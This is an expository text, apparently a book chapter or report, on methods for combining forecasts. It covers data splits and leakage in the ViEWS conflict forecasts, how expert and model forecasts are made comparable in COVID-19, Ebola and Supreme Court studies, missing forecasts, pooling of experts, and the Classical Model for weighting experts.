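A publication delay of one quarter moves the start of testing to origin 64, because the outcome of quarter 63 is not published until then. If the analyst is working at the end of quarter 80, that quarter's outcome is not yet available, so the last usable test origin is 75. The delay removes two of the 14 test forecasts, or one if the analyst waits for the final figure. Training also loses one observation, because at origin 40 the latest known outcome is that of quarter 39. If the models' inputs arrive late too, each forecast must extend five quarters past the latest data.

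For a record of *T* quarters that ends in the present, the number of test forecasts is

$$N = T - c - 2h - 2d + 1.$$

Each extra quarter of horizon removes two test forecasts, one from each end of the test period. With the same calibration origins and no delay, a one-quarter horizon would leave 20 test forecasts, an eight-quarter horizon six, and an eleven-quarter horizon none.

The analyst can use the origins in the second gap for calibration by updating the weights throughout the test. The outcome of the forecast from origin 60 is available at origin 64, so that forecast can then be added to the calibration data. By the last test origin, the weights would be based on 33 forecasts instead of 20. The test score would then measure the updating procedure rather than one fixed set of weights.

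### How ViEWS divides its data

A system that forecasts at many horizons needs a different gap for each. ViEWS has 36 horizons, from one month to three years. Hegre and colleagues divide its data as follows:

| Use | Training | Calibration | Test or forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | January 1990–December 2012 | January 2013–December 2015 | January 2016–December 2018 |
| Live forecasts | January 1990–December 2015 | January 2016–December 2018 | January 2020–December 2022 |

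With either set of dates they follow the same five steps:

1. They train a separate version of each model for each horizon on the training period.
2. They use these versions to forecast every month of the calibration period. A six-month forecast for June 2014, for example, uses inputs up to December 2013.
3. They compare the forecasts with the outcomes to correct the models, set the ensemble weights and choose hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before a model is fitted.
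4. They retrain the models on the training and calibration periods together.
5. They forecast the test period or the real future.

In the last step, Hegre and colleagues make live forecasts using only the latest data, so January 2020 gets a one-month forecast, February 2020 a two-month forecast, and so on. For the evaluation, they instead forecast every month of the test period at every horizon.

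The pilot version of ViEWS (Hegre, Allansson and colleagues, 2019) used the live procedure for weighting and evaluation as well. That gave only one month of outcomes per horizon, or 36 combinations of month and horizon in all. The newer design gives 36 months per horizon, or 1,296 combinations, which makes separate weights for each horizon possible. At horizons of one and six months, the most important components were a model of each country's conflict history and a broad model that uses all the inputs. At 36 months, the most important was a model based mainly on development indicators, such as poverty and health.

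Parameters stay fixed within each period, although the forecast origin moves every month. Refitting the models monthly would take much more computation. The country ensemble has 16 models, each fitted separately for 36 horizons, which makes 576 fits, or 1,152 with both training and retraining. Refitting for each of the 72 calibration and test months would take about 41,000 fits for each of the three types of violence that ViEWS forecasts.

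### What the ViEWS evaluation found

In the pilot, equal weights did as well as estimated ones. In the new version, EBMA consistently beat equal weights in country-level forecasts of state-based conflict, in which at least one side is a government. Hegre and colleagues attribute the improvement to the larger amount of calibration data. They also point out that weighting allows an ensemble to include specialised models, such as one trained only on the outbreak of new conflicts, that would make a simple average less accurate. Because they also changed the set of models, the comparison with the pilot doesn't show how much each change contributed.

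EBMA did not improve forecasts for grid cells about 55 kilometres across, and Hegre and colleagues kept equal weights for these cells. One explanation they suggest is that violence is rare in any single cell. *Forecasting fatalities* (2022), a ViEWS report on a later version of the system, puts the share of cell-months with no deaths at 99.6%, compared with 87.5% for country-months. A calibration period with millions of rows may still contain few events that distinguish one model from another.

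Hegre and colleagues also compared the new country ensemble with the pilot's on 2016 to 2018, averaging over all horizons and counting any month with at least one battle death as conflict. Besides the Brier score, they report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when the forecasts rank cases better. It combines the share of warnings that were correct with the share of conflicts that had a warning.

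| Type of violence | Brier score, pilot | Brier score, new | Precision-recall area, pilot | Precision-recall area, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-based | 0.097 | 0.075 | 0.838 | 0.864 |
| Between non-state groups | 0.087 | 0.068 | 0.785 | 0.792 |
| Against civilians | 0.115 | 0.084 | 0.783 | 0.801 |

The fall from 0.097 to 0.075 may not be due to EBMA alone, because the pilot also used different models and had no versions trained for each horizon. The Brier scores improved by 22% to 27%, but the ranking measure improved by only 1% to 3%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from better probabilities for countries that the pilot already ranked about right. The pilot rarely gave a probability above 0.75 or below 0.05. In the new ensemble, forecasts cluster around 0.90 for months with state-based conflict and around 0.02 for months without it. The new scores may slightly overstate the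 ensemble's accuracy, because Hegre and colleagues also used the test years to check whether any model should be dropped.

By then ViEWS had also published live forecasts every month from July 2018 to December 2019. Hegre and colleagues found them roughly as good as the pilot's backtest, its evaluation on past data, had indicated. They conclude that their out-of-sample evaluation gives a precise indication of expected performance. The live record supports a narrower claim, because it covers 18 sets of forecasts at the one-month horizon, one set at 18 months and none beyond that. The measures they compared show how well the forecasts ranked cases but not whether the probabilities were accurate. All of these forecasts also came from the pilot, which used equal weights.

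### Old weights on retrained models

In the ViEWS evaluation, the weights come from the errors of models trained on data to 2012, but the test uses models retrained on data to 2015. The weights are right for the retrained models only if retraining leaves their relative accuracy unchanged. Retraining usually helps some models more than others, especially flexible models and those whose inputs go back only a few years.

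In the earlier example of a model and an expert, the model had 36 coefficients and 60 months of training data. Suppose the analyst adds a 36-month calibration period to the training data and retrains the model. With 96 months of data, its squared error on new outcomes falls from 4 to 2.5 × (1 + 36/96) ≈ 3.44, while the expert's stays at 2.

| Model version | Weight on the model | Squared error of the ensemble |
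|---|---|---|
| Trained on 60 months | 0.33 | 1.333 |
| Retrained on 96 months, old weight | 0.33 | 1.271 |
| Retrained on 96 months, ideal weight | 0.37 | 1.264 |

Retraining gives nearly all of the available improvement even if the old weight is kept. In ViEWS, the training data grows by only 13%, from 276 to 312 months, so any shift in the ideal weights is probably small too.

The corrections may be a bigger problem. If a model trained on data up to 2012 gives probabilities that are too high, and retraining fixes this, a correction learned from the old version will make the new version's probabilities too low. The 2022 report describes the same practice of carrying both weights and corrections over to retrained models. An analyst can check for this problem by scoring the old and retrained versions on the test period with the same weights and corrections. If the retrained ensemble does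 worse, the mismatch is the likely reason.

This weakness doesn't make the evaluation misleading, because Hegre and colleagues retrain in the same way before issuing live forecasts. The test score therefore already reflects any accuracy lost to the mismatch.

### Outcomes later than the forecast origin

The other weakness is that the forecasts rely on data from after the date they are supposed to have been made, which could make the evaluation too favourable. For example, a 36-month forecast for January 2016 uses inputs up to January 2013, but the retrained model and the weights were fitted to outcomes up to December 2015.

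At a horizon of *s* months, this affects the first *s* − 1 months of the test period. That is none of the 36 months at a one-month horizon, 11 at one year and 35 at three years. Across all horizons, it affects 630 of the 1,296 combinations of month and horizon, or 49%. The calibration forecasts have the same problem, because the models behind them were trained on outcomes up to December 2012.

The main article leaves the details of the procedure to an online appendix, so this reading is based on the article's five steps and the ViEWS documentation. The documentation's sample code supports it: the model trains on data up to December 2012, then produces a three-month forecast for January 2013 from inputs that end in October 2012.

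The effect could be small, since the extra outcomes cover only three of 26 years and the inputs include nothing from after the forecast origin. But the test cases are unusually close to the training cases. At the 36-month horizon, the last training case pairs inputs from December 2012 with the outcome of December 2015, and the first test case pairs inputs from January 2013 with the outcome of January 2016. Political institutions and development indicators barely change in a month, and wars usually continue from one month to the next, so a flexible model can do well by matching each country to its own last training case. This is much harder in live use. The models behind the January 2020 forecasts were trained on outcomes up to December 2018. At the 36-month horizon, their last training inputs therefore came from December 2015, four years before the inputs used for the forecasts.

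The overlap might help explain why the model based on development indicators was the most important at 36 months. Hegre and colleagues had expected slow-changing factors to matter most at long horizons, and that may well be the whole explanation, but the overlap would produce the same pattern.

The published forecasts can't resolve this question, because they matched the pilot's backtest, which used a single origin for every forecast and so didn't have this problem.

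An analyst who keeps the same test period can avoid the problem by scoring only forecasts made in December 2015 or later. That would leave 25 test months at the one-year horizon and one at the three-year horizon. Refitting the models at each forecast origin would keep more test months, but the weights would also have to be based only on outcomes known at that origin. For a three-year forecast made in January 2013, the calibration period would have to end by that month.

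Forecasts made before the outcomes are known avoid the problem. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), one of the two institutes behind ViEWS, describes a contest in which teams submitted forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 and received scores as the outcomes came in. As of February 2025, a ViEWS benchmark model was ahead of all the entrants, both for countries and for smaller areas.

### The periods in use in 2026

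ViEWS (now spelled VIEWS) has since lengthened its calibration and test periods from 36 to 48 months. The 2022 report uses 1990 to 2012 for training, 2013 to 2016 for calibration and 2017 to 2020 for testing. For live forecasts, the general rule in VIEWS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* is that calibration covers the 48 months up to the end of the latest annual conflict data on which the team has retrained its models, and training covers everything from January 1990 until calibration begins.

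A "predictor updating period" separates calibration from the forecasts. During this period, provisional monthly data supply the models' latest inputs but don't affect their parameters or weights. In the release based on data to August 2023, training ended in December 2017 and calibration ran from January 2018 to December 2021. The updating period covered the next 20 months, and the forecasts began in September 2023. This publication delay is much longer than the one in the 80-quarter calendar.

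According to VIEWS's *Model Directory*, the current model, fatalities003, has been in use since November 2025. If it follows the same rule and the team has retrained it on data for 2025, the periods in late 2026 are:

| Use | Training | Calibration | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | January 1990–December 2017 | January 2018–December 2021 | January 2022–December 2025 |
| Live forecasts | January 1990–December 2021 | January 2022–December 2025 | – |

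If the latest retraining data are from 2024, every date except January 1990 moves back a year. The division may have changed in other ways, because the FAQ's dated example comes from the previous model and the partitions in VIEWS's current software are named calibration, validation and forecasting.

A 48-month test period would reduce the overlap at long horizons but not remove it. If the evaluation otherwise works as it did in 2020, 13 of the 48 test months at the three-year horizon would have forecast origins in or after the month of the last calibration outcome, compared with one of 36 then.

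## Making expert and model forecasts comparable

Experts can't forecast from an earlier origin as a model can, because they know too much about what happened next. Even an economist who has forgotten the US growth figure for 2016 will remember that there was no recession, and asking them to disregard this won't remove its influence. An expert forecast can therefore be used for weighting or testing only if someone recorded it before the outcome.

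Economists' answers to past surveys have the advantage of being free of look-ahead bias, as Capistrán and Timmermann (2008) point out in *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*. A backtested model can acquire this bias from its parameters, from how the analyst chose it, or from data that statisticians have since revised. An economist who answered a survey in 1995 could not have seen growth figures published in 1998, but a model fitted to today's data file uses them unless the analyst finds an older version. The experts' answers are fixed, so the analyst usually has to make the two sets of forecasts comparable by changing the model's inputs.

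### What has to match

The table lists what the analyst needs to check. The resolution source is the publication that settles the question, and a data vintage is a dataset as it stood on a given date.

| What must match | What the analyst checks |
|---|---|
| Question wording | Both forecasts concern the same quantity, place and dates, in formats that allow the same score |
| Resolution source | The same publication settles the outcome for both |
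| Information cut-off | Neither forecast uses anything that appeared after the forecast origin |
| Horizon | The time from the forecast origin to the outcome is the same |
| Data vintage | The model's inputs are the figures as they stood at the forecast origin |

Wording is easiest to match before anyone makes a forecast. In *Chimeric forecasting*, McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict US COVID-19 cases and deaths, and based the rules for settling each question on the instructions that modelling teams had received.

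The answer format can also cause a mismatch. For *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (2025), Munday, Rosello and colleagues interviewed experts during an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. For each health zone on a list, experts distributed 20 chips, each representing a 5% probability, over ranges of case numbers. They could also name other zones where they saw more than a 5% chance of a case. Munday and colleagues assumed zero probability for every zone an expert left out. To treat the models the same way, they set any model probability below 5% to zero.

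The data used to score forecasts can change after the forecasts are made. For *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2024) collected forecasts of deaths in the summer of 2021, when the official count covered deaths within 28 days of a positive test. In August 2022 the data supplier, Johns Hopkins University, switched to counting deaths with COVID-19 on the death certificate and revised its whole series, mostly upwards. Bosse and colleagues therefore scored the forecasts against the figures available in 2021. Scoring against the revised series would have penalised people for correctly predicting the original count, and favoured any model refitted to the revised data.

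An analyst can enforce an information cut-off for a model by removing later data, but has to trust people to observe it. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, let participants submit until noon on Tuesday but asked them to use only what was available by Monday night, the models' cut-off. The forecast weeks ended on Saturdays, so "one week ahead" meant five days after that Monday and "four weeks ahead" meant 26. An expert who forecast a full seven days ahead would have had a harder task than a model forecasting "one week ahead".

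The Ebola study had a larger mismatch. The models used data up to the last day before the month they were forecasting, while the experts were interviewed several days earlier, and in some cases two weeks earlier. Suppose a quantity changes every week by a random amount with a variance of 1. A model forecasts it four weeks ahead, and an equally skilled expert forecasts the same value two weeks earlier. Their expected squared errors are 4 and 6, so weights inversely proportional to these errors would give the expert 0.4. The expert's weight should be zero, because the model uses all of the expert's information and two more weeks of data. The Bates and Granger formula gives this result because it allows for the correlation between the errors.

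Munday and colleagues suggest that analysts could treat such delays as an inherent part of collecting expert forecasts. This is reasonable if the experts will also answer early when the ensemble is in use, because their weight should then reflect the delay. If the delay was an accident of scheduling, the analyst can rerun the model with only the data available on each interview date.

The choice of data vintage affects the outcomes used for scoring as well as the model's inputs. Capistrán and Timmermann score economic forecasts against the first published figure, since later figures may reflect changes in method that no forecaster could have expected. If nobody kept the old versions of the inputs, an analyst can withhold each figure from the model until its original publication date, but the model will still use revised numbers.

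### The Supreme Court votes

The Supreme Court data that Montgomery and colleagues used meet most of these conditions. The experts and the algorithm both predicted whether each justice would vote to affirm the lower court's decision, and both sets of predictions could be checked against the rulings.

The algorithm consisted of classification trees, which make predictions using a series of questions about a case, such as which court it came from and the ideological direction of that court's ruling. The 83 experts, who included academics, appellate lawyers, former Supreme Court clerks and law school deans, predicted cases in their own specialities. The researchers sought three experts for every case but didn't always find them.

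Montgomery and colleagues pooled the experts' forecasts into one average because each expert predicted only a handful of the 67 cases, so a separate weight for each expert would have depended on a few rulings. The average could also reflect uncertainty. For example, if two of three experts expected a vote to affirm, the average was 0.67.

Along with the weights and the Brier scores on the test votes, the table shows the number of votes predicted correctly and the area under the ROC curve. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen vote to affirm received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen vote to reverse.

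| Forecast | Weight | Brier score | Votes predicted correctly | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 0.32 | 0.29 | 151 (70.6%) | 0.66 |
| Experts' average | 0.68 | 0.23 | 161 (75.2%) | 0.62 |
| EBMA ensemble | – | 0.18 | 165 (77.1%) | 0.70 |
| Always "reverse" | – | 0.29 | 152 (71.0%) | 0.50 |

The algorithm predicted one fewer vote correctly than always predicting a reversal would have, but it ranked the votes slightly better than the experts did, which may be why it still received about a third of the weight. The ensemble predicted only four more votes correctly than the experts, and the 214 test votes come from only about two dozen cases.

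Montgomery and colleagues used cases with 2001 docket numbers (395 votes) for calibration and cases with 2002 docket numbers for testing, a division they call "slightly arbitrary". Docket numbers roughly indicate the age of a case, but the Court doesn't hear cases or announce rulings in that order. Some of the calibration rulings may therefore have come after some of the test rulings. If so, nobody could have calculated these weights in time to forecast all of the test cases.

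This is a weaker form of leakage than asking experts about cases already decided, because every component forecast still came before its ruling. With two components, the calibration data determined only one free weight and a simple correction for each component, so the effect on the score is probably small. A stricter design would order the cases by date of ruling and test only on predictions made after the last calibration ruling. It would need the date of every prediction and might leave few test cases, since all the cases came from about a year of the Court's work.

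### Six rounds of COVID-19 forecasts

The study by McAndrew and colleagues is closer to how a mixed ensemble would work in practice, because the same people and models could forecast repeatedly. They ran a monthly survey from January to June 2021 on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and added a similar site, Good Judgment Open, in February. In each survey, participants predicted one week's US cases and one week's US deaths, for a total of 12 outcomes.

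The forecasts came from 68 people on Metaculus, 323 on Good Judgment Open and 46 computational models in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Most of the people were ordinary users of the two sites, but McAndrew and colleagues also invited 16 infectious disease experts. The team converted people's answers to the Hub's format, with seven quantiles for cases and 23 for deaths, and scored forecasts with the weighted interval score.

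The surveys often closed after the models' Monday deadline, by as much as six days in January. McAndrew and colleagues therefore counted only the forecasts people made by that deadline. This excluded some forecasts, because people tended to answer shortly before a survey closed. The average person missed 71% of the forecasts with the earlier cut-off and 66% without it, while the average model missed 34%.

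The analyst then has to decide what to do about the gaps. McAndrew and colleagues compared three treatments:

- **Complete case** keeps only members that have made every forecast so far.
- **Spotty memory** keeps members that answered both questions in the current round, and fills in any earlier forecasts they missed.
- **Defer to the crowd** keeps everyone who has ever made a forecast, and fills in their current forecasts too if necessary.

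The five methods used to fill in missing forecasts range from taking the mean or median of the other members' forecasts to more elaborate regressions. All five rely on the other members' forecasts of the same outcome, so the filled-in forecast resembles theirs. Any weight given to the absent member is therefore mostly extra weight on the others.

For cases, adding human forecasts to the models improved the ensemble under several of these treatments. The largest improvement, 8,624 points on the weighted interval score, came from spotty memory with the median. Equally weighting the members with complete records gave an improvement of about 2,800 points over an equally weighted ensemble of models. McAndrew and colleagues consider this simple version some of their best evidence that human judgement helps. For deaths, adding human forecasts made little difference or made the ensemble worse. The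 researchers suggest that the models did well on deaths because they used reported cases as an early signal, which people may not have done.

These averages depend heavily on the early rounds, because cases fell a long way between January and June and errors measured in numbers of cases tend to be larger when there are more cases. In all six rounds, the median case forecasts from the people and the models were either both too high or both too low. Averaging them could therefore reduce the larger error, but the two errors could not offset each other.

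McAndrew and colleagues also compared equal weights with performance weights, which they chose to give the best score on past rounds. The table shows the results for the performance weights.

| Missing forecasts | Outcome | People only | Models only | People and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotty memory | Cases | Similar | Similar | Similar |
| Spotty memory | Deaths | Worse | Better | Similar |
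| Defer to the crowd | Cases | Better | Unclear | Worse |
| Defer to the crowd | Deaths | Better | Worse | Better |

The article's text describes the unclear result as an improvement, but a figure caption describes it as a deterioration. For deaths, the treatment of missing forecasts reversed the results for people and for models, so the comparison doesn't favour either kind of weights. McAndrew and colleagues also consider the question open and call the study exploratory.

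The performance weights were based on very little data. The second round's weights depended on one earlier round, and the last round's on five, which provided ten outcomes. The procedure had to use these to weight what could be hundreds of people and models. The forecast horizon also changed from two weeks to three in May, so the May weights came entirely from two-week forecasts. If the procedure averaged the scores for cases and deaths together, as its formula suggests, the much larger errors for cases would have largely determined the weights for deaths too.

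In the preprint, McAndrew and colleagues found the largest improvement for cases with a decision tree and "defer to the crowd", rather than with the median and "spotty memory". This difference also suggests that the results are unstable, since with only six rounds, modest changes to an analysis can change which combination performs best.

### Missing forecasts and changing panels

Long-running panels also have many gaps. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has asked economists for quarterly forecasts of the US economy since 1968. Bürgi (2023), in *How to Deal With Missing Observations in Surveys of Professional Forecasters*, counts almost 450 contributors over 210 quarters, with an average of 19 forecasts each. Two such contributors choosing their quarters at random would overlap in fewer than two quarters on average. Real contributors tend to take part for a stretch of years, so contemporaries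 overlap more than this and others don't overlap at all. Without overlap, an analyst can't estimate the correlation between two people's errors.

Capistrán and Timmermann used participation in this survey to simulate panels of 20 forecasters. Even a frequent participant who answered in one quarter had only an 84% chance of answering in the next, and therefore about a 4% chance of answering in all of the next 19. To estimate regression weights, Capistrán and Timmermann needed at least 20 forecasts in a row from each person. Too few people qualified in about a third of the simulated periods, so the weights in those periods had to be equal. In the remaining periods, the regression excluded everyone with a shorter record.

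Capistrán and Timmermann propose averaging whatever forecasts are available and correcting the average:

$$\tilde y_t = \alpha + \beta\,\bar f_t,$$

where *f̄*ₜ is the average forecast and a regression on past outcomes supplies α and β. This requires only two coefficients, however many people join or leave. It was the best method overall in the simulations. With actual survey forecasts of 14 economic variables, the simple average was hard to beat, but a version that applied the correction only when it improved the fit enough had smaller errors for close to half of the variables.

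Capistrán and Timmermann found very little evidence that less accurate forecasters are more likely to drop out. Past accuracy helped to predict exits for only a few variables, and often the more accurate forecasters were more likely to leave. A long record makes a forecaster's accuracy easier to estimate, but it is weak evidence that the forecaster is accurate.

Gaps also distort scores when people skip the difficult periods. Suppose a model's squared error is 1.5 in quiet months and 8.5 in turbulent ones, for an average of 5. An expert who forecasts only in quiet months has a squared error of 2. Comparing the two averages gives the expert an inverse-error weight of 0.71. But the expert was less accurate than the model in the months that both forecast, and the weight should be 0.43. The simplest remedy is to compare members only on outcomes that both forecast. Bosse and colleagues instead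 gave anyone who missed a week the median score of that week's participants when ranking forecasters in their UK tournament, so nobody could gain much by avoiding a difficult week.

Filling in the missing forecasts keeps more of the data. Bürgi derives a method that assumes forecasters keep part of their previous difference from the average. If someone's last forecast of growth for a given quarter was one percentage point above the average, and people typically keep 60% of such a difference, the method puts their missing forecast 0.6 points above the new average. Bürgi tested this by deleting 10% of the forecasts in real surveys and trying to recover them. No method was best for every purpose, but this one usually did well, while leaving the gaps or repeating the person's last forecast did not. But the deletions were random, and Bürgi notes that real gaps are not entirely random. A forecaster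 who skips a survey because they hold an unusual view may be much further from the average than any of these methods would estimate.

A filled-in forecast is an estimate of what an expert would have said. The analyst can reasonably use it in the ensemble in the expert's place, but if the analyst also scores it as part of the expert's record, the expert's weight will partly depend on forecasts the expert never made.

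### Pooling before weighting

Pooling the experts before weighting them, as in the Supreme Court study, avoids most of these problems because the panel has a forecast whenever at least one member does. In the German and Polish study by Bosse and colleagues, most of the 32 participants stopped after one submission. Only two forecast every week, and both had helped write the study. Individual weights would have been almost impossible to estimate, but averaging the available forecasts gave a complete weekly record that could enter the ensemble as a single component alongside the models.

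Pooling also affects what "equal weights" means. In each main round of the Ebola study, 8 to 10 experts and two models made forecasts. A simple average of ten experts and two models would have given the models a sixth of the total weight, and adding experts would have reduced that share. Munday and colleagues instead averaged the experts and the models separately and gave each group half the weight. Including the models improved the forecasts for zones on the main list, at least for the chance of two or more cases, but made them worse for zones outside the list.

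The disadvantage is that a good expert counts no more than a poor one. This may matter little if nobody is reliably better than the rest. Munday and colleagues found that individual experts often beat the ensembles on particular forecasts but none beat them overall.

A pooled panel also becomes less accurate when it shrinks. If each expert's error has variance σ² and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* unbiased experts has an expected squared error of

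$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

The number of experts behind each forecast in the German and Polish study ranged from two to ten. If each expert's errors had a variance of 1 and the correlation between experts' errors were 0.5, the expected squared error of their average forecast would be 0.75 for two experts and 0.55 for ten. When combined with a model whose squared error is 0.6, the panel's inverse-error weight would rise from 0.44 to 0.52. This change is modest, so one weight for the whole panel is usually good enough unless the panel's size in live use will be very different from its size during calibration.

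### Experts who have seen the model

Many experts look at a model before they forecast. The Ebola models' results were on a public dashboard, so some of the experts may have used them. Participants in both studies by Bosse and colleagues could consult any model. In companies, people often start from the computer's forecast. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* cites a study of 240 US corporations in which only 11% used forecasting software, but 60% of those routinely adjusted its output.

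Seeing the model's forecast first can make the expert more accurate, but the ensemble then counts the model twice. Suppose a model and an expert's independent view both have a squared error of 4, with uncorrelated errors. Averaging them gives a squared error of 2. If the expert sees the model's forecast first and moves halfway towards it, the expert's forecast is already that average. Weights inversely proportional to squared error would then be 2/3 for the expert and 1/3 for the model. Since half of the expert's forecast comes from the model, the model's total weight is 2/3, and the ensemble's squared error rises to 2.22. Using the expert's forecast alone would be more accurate.

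The best solution is to record two forecasts from each expert, one before seeing the model's forecast and one after. If only one is possible, it should be collected under the same conditions during calibration as in live use, because a weight learned from experts who hadn't seen the model's forecast is wrong for experts who have.

The same problem arises if experts see each other's forecasts. Both websites in the COVID-19 study showed users the current consensus, so the users' errors were probably more alike than if they had worked separately.

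The benchmark can also include the expert forecasts being compared with it. The official Hub ensemble for Germany and Poland included forecasts submitted by Bosse and colleagues, so they recalculated it without any of their own forecasts before making the comparison. Two weeks ahead, the crowd forecasts scored 11% better than the recalculated ensemble for cases and 26% worse for deaths.

In the UK study by Bosse and colleagues, participants could forecast cases and deaths directly or forecast the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. For the reproduction number, they started from a model's estimate, which they could adjust, and a simulation converted the result into cases and deaths. These forecasts were about as good as direct ones for cases but worse for deaths. They are best treated as versions of the model, since a participant who changes nothing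 submits the model's default forecast.

### Human forecasts as data for a model

An analyst can also use human forecasts as inputs to a model, which removes the need to estimate an ensemble weight from past rounds. McAndrew, Lechmanik and colleagues (2024), in *Chimeric Forecasting*, did this for the 2023/24 US influenza season. They asked 25 people on Metaculus when hospital admissions would peak in each of ten states and how high the peak would be, and collected 696 forecasts. Metaculus combined these using proprietary weights that depend on each person's past performance.

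The researchers compared two versions of the same epidemic model. The control version learned only from weekly hospital admissions. In the mixed version, the probability of any set of parameters θ also depended on how plausible people found the peak that those parameters implied:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{data, people}) \propto p(\theta)\times\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(o_t \mid \theta)\times f(\tau_\theta,\rho_\theta).$$

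Here *o*ₜ is the number of admissions in week *t*, and *f* is the probability density that people gave to a peak of size ρ in week τ. McAndrew and colleagues allowed for a weight on the human term but fixed it at one, a choice they call naive. The human forecast contributes only one term, while the admissions add another every week, so the human forecast's influence tends to fade as the season goes on.

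The table shows how the mixed model and the human forecasts alone compared with the control. A value of −0.86 means the weighted interval score was 86% lower, and therefore better.

| Forecast | Four weeks before the peak | At the peak | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak size, mixed model | −0.86 | −0.97 | −0.47 |
| Peak size, people alone | −0.94 | −0.85 | 4.26 |
| Peak week, mixed model | −0.66 | −0.59 | −0.25 |
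| Peak week, people alone | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.91 |

Before the peak, when a forecast is most useful, the mixed model and the human forecasters alone performed about equally well, and both were much better than the control. The mixed model could also forecast admissions in every week, which the human forecasters were not asked to do. For forecasts made at least five weeks before the peak, it beat the control at horizons of more than four weeks, but it did worse at shorter horizons near the peak.

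McAndrew and colleagues also extended the forecasts to the other 40 states by modelling each state's past admissions as a mixture of those in the original ten. The extended forecasts of the peak week were about as good as the originals, but forecasts of the peak size were worse.

The control, which used no human forecasts, was easy to beat early in the season. McAndrew and colleagues explain that it tended to assume too many people could still catch influenza, and so it predicted explosive growth. Limiting the peak to sizes seen in earlier seasons might have prevented much of this without human forecasts. The human forecasts are also not independent of the admissions data, because people could see the latest figures when they answered, so some information is counted twice, as it is when an expert has seen the model.

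The fixed weight allows the use of forecasters with no record on these questions, but one season is not enough to tell whether 1 is a good value for it. McAndrew and colleagues suggest relying more on admissions data to forecast the next four weeks and more on people to forecast beyond that. To estimate how much more, they would need human forecasts of the peak from several past seasons, which would in effect be a calibration period.

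## Calibration questions for experts without a forecasting record

Recorded forecasts are the best basis for an expert's weight, but many specialists have never made any. An analyst can instead test them on calibration questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst knows or will soon learn. The best-known way to turn the results into weights is the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology developed in the late 1980s. Analysts have since used it for subjects including nuclear safety, volcanic hazards and melting ice sheets. Hanea and Nane describe it as fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

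### From answers to weights

For every question, each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The statistical accuracy score measures how well the actual shares match. If *s*ₖ is the share of the *N* true answers that fell in range *k*, and *p*ₖ is the share that should have, the analyst calculates the likelihood-ratio statistic

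$$T = 2N\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}.$$

The score is the probability that an accurate expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance, according to a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. It is close to 0 for an expert whose percentiles are clearly wrong. Its older name is the calibration score.

The information score measures how concentrated an expert's forecasts are. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. If *r*ᵢₖ is the fraction of this interval covered by the expert's range *k* on question *i*, the score is

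$$I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_{ik}}.$$

Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if statistical accuracy is below a cut-off.

Suppose four experts forecast next week's cases of a disease in ten districts. To keep the arithmetic short, each expert gives the same percentiles for every district. The actual case counts are 22, 41, 48, 53, 57, 62, 66, 73, 82 and 97.

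| Expert | Percentiles (5th, 50th, 95th) | True answers in each range | Statistical accuracy | Information | Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 60, 90 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| B | 45, 60, 75 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| C | 50, 60, 70 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.31 | 0 |
| D | 10, 60, 110 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

For expert A, *T* = 20 × (0.2 ln 2 + 0.8 ln 0.889) ≈ 0.89, which gives a score of 0.83. This is the highest possible score with ten questions, because a perfect score would require 5% of the answers, or half an answer, to fall in each tail. The interval for the information score runs from 10 to 110 before the extension and from 0 to 120 after it. Expert A's percentiles divide the extended interval into quarters, so the information score is 0.9 ln(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 ln(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.37.

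Statistical accuracy varies much more than information, so experts gain nothing by giving intervals that are far too narrow. C has six answers outside the 90% interval, compared with two for A. C's statistical accuracy is lower than A's by a factor of more than 400, while C's information is higher by a factor of less than four. D has good statistical accuracy but gets little weight because D's intervals are so wide that they provide almost no information.

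The analyst then averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights. The resulting 90% interval runs from about 30 to 90. With equal weights for all four experts, it would run from 19 to 101.

Instead of using a fixed cut-off, the analyst can try every possible one and keep the one that gives the combined forecast the highest product of the two scores. This optimisation often leaves only one or two experts. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* describes a study of Asian carp in Lake Erie in which 11 experts answered 15 questions and nine scored above 0.05. Without a cut-off, the most accurate expert would have received 19% of the weight. Optimisation gave that expert all of it, although two others had slightly higher products. A cut-off removes the least accurate experts first, so it couldn't keep those two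 without also keeping the most accurate one.

### Cross-validation over the questions

A direct test would compare the weighted forecast with the outcomes of the questions of interest. Those outcomes often arrive decades later or never, which is usually why someone asked experts. Early evaluations therefore scored the weighted forecasts on the calibration questions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes this approach for reusing the questions that set the weights and for judging the method by its own weighting formula.

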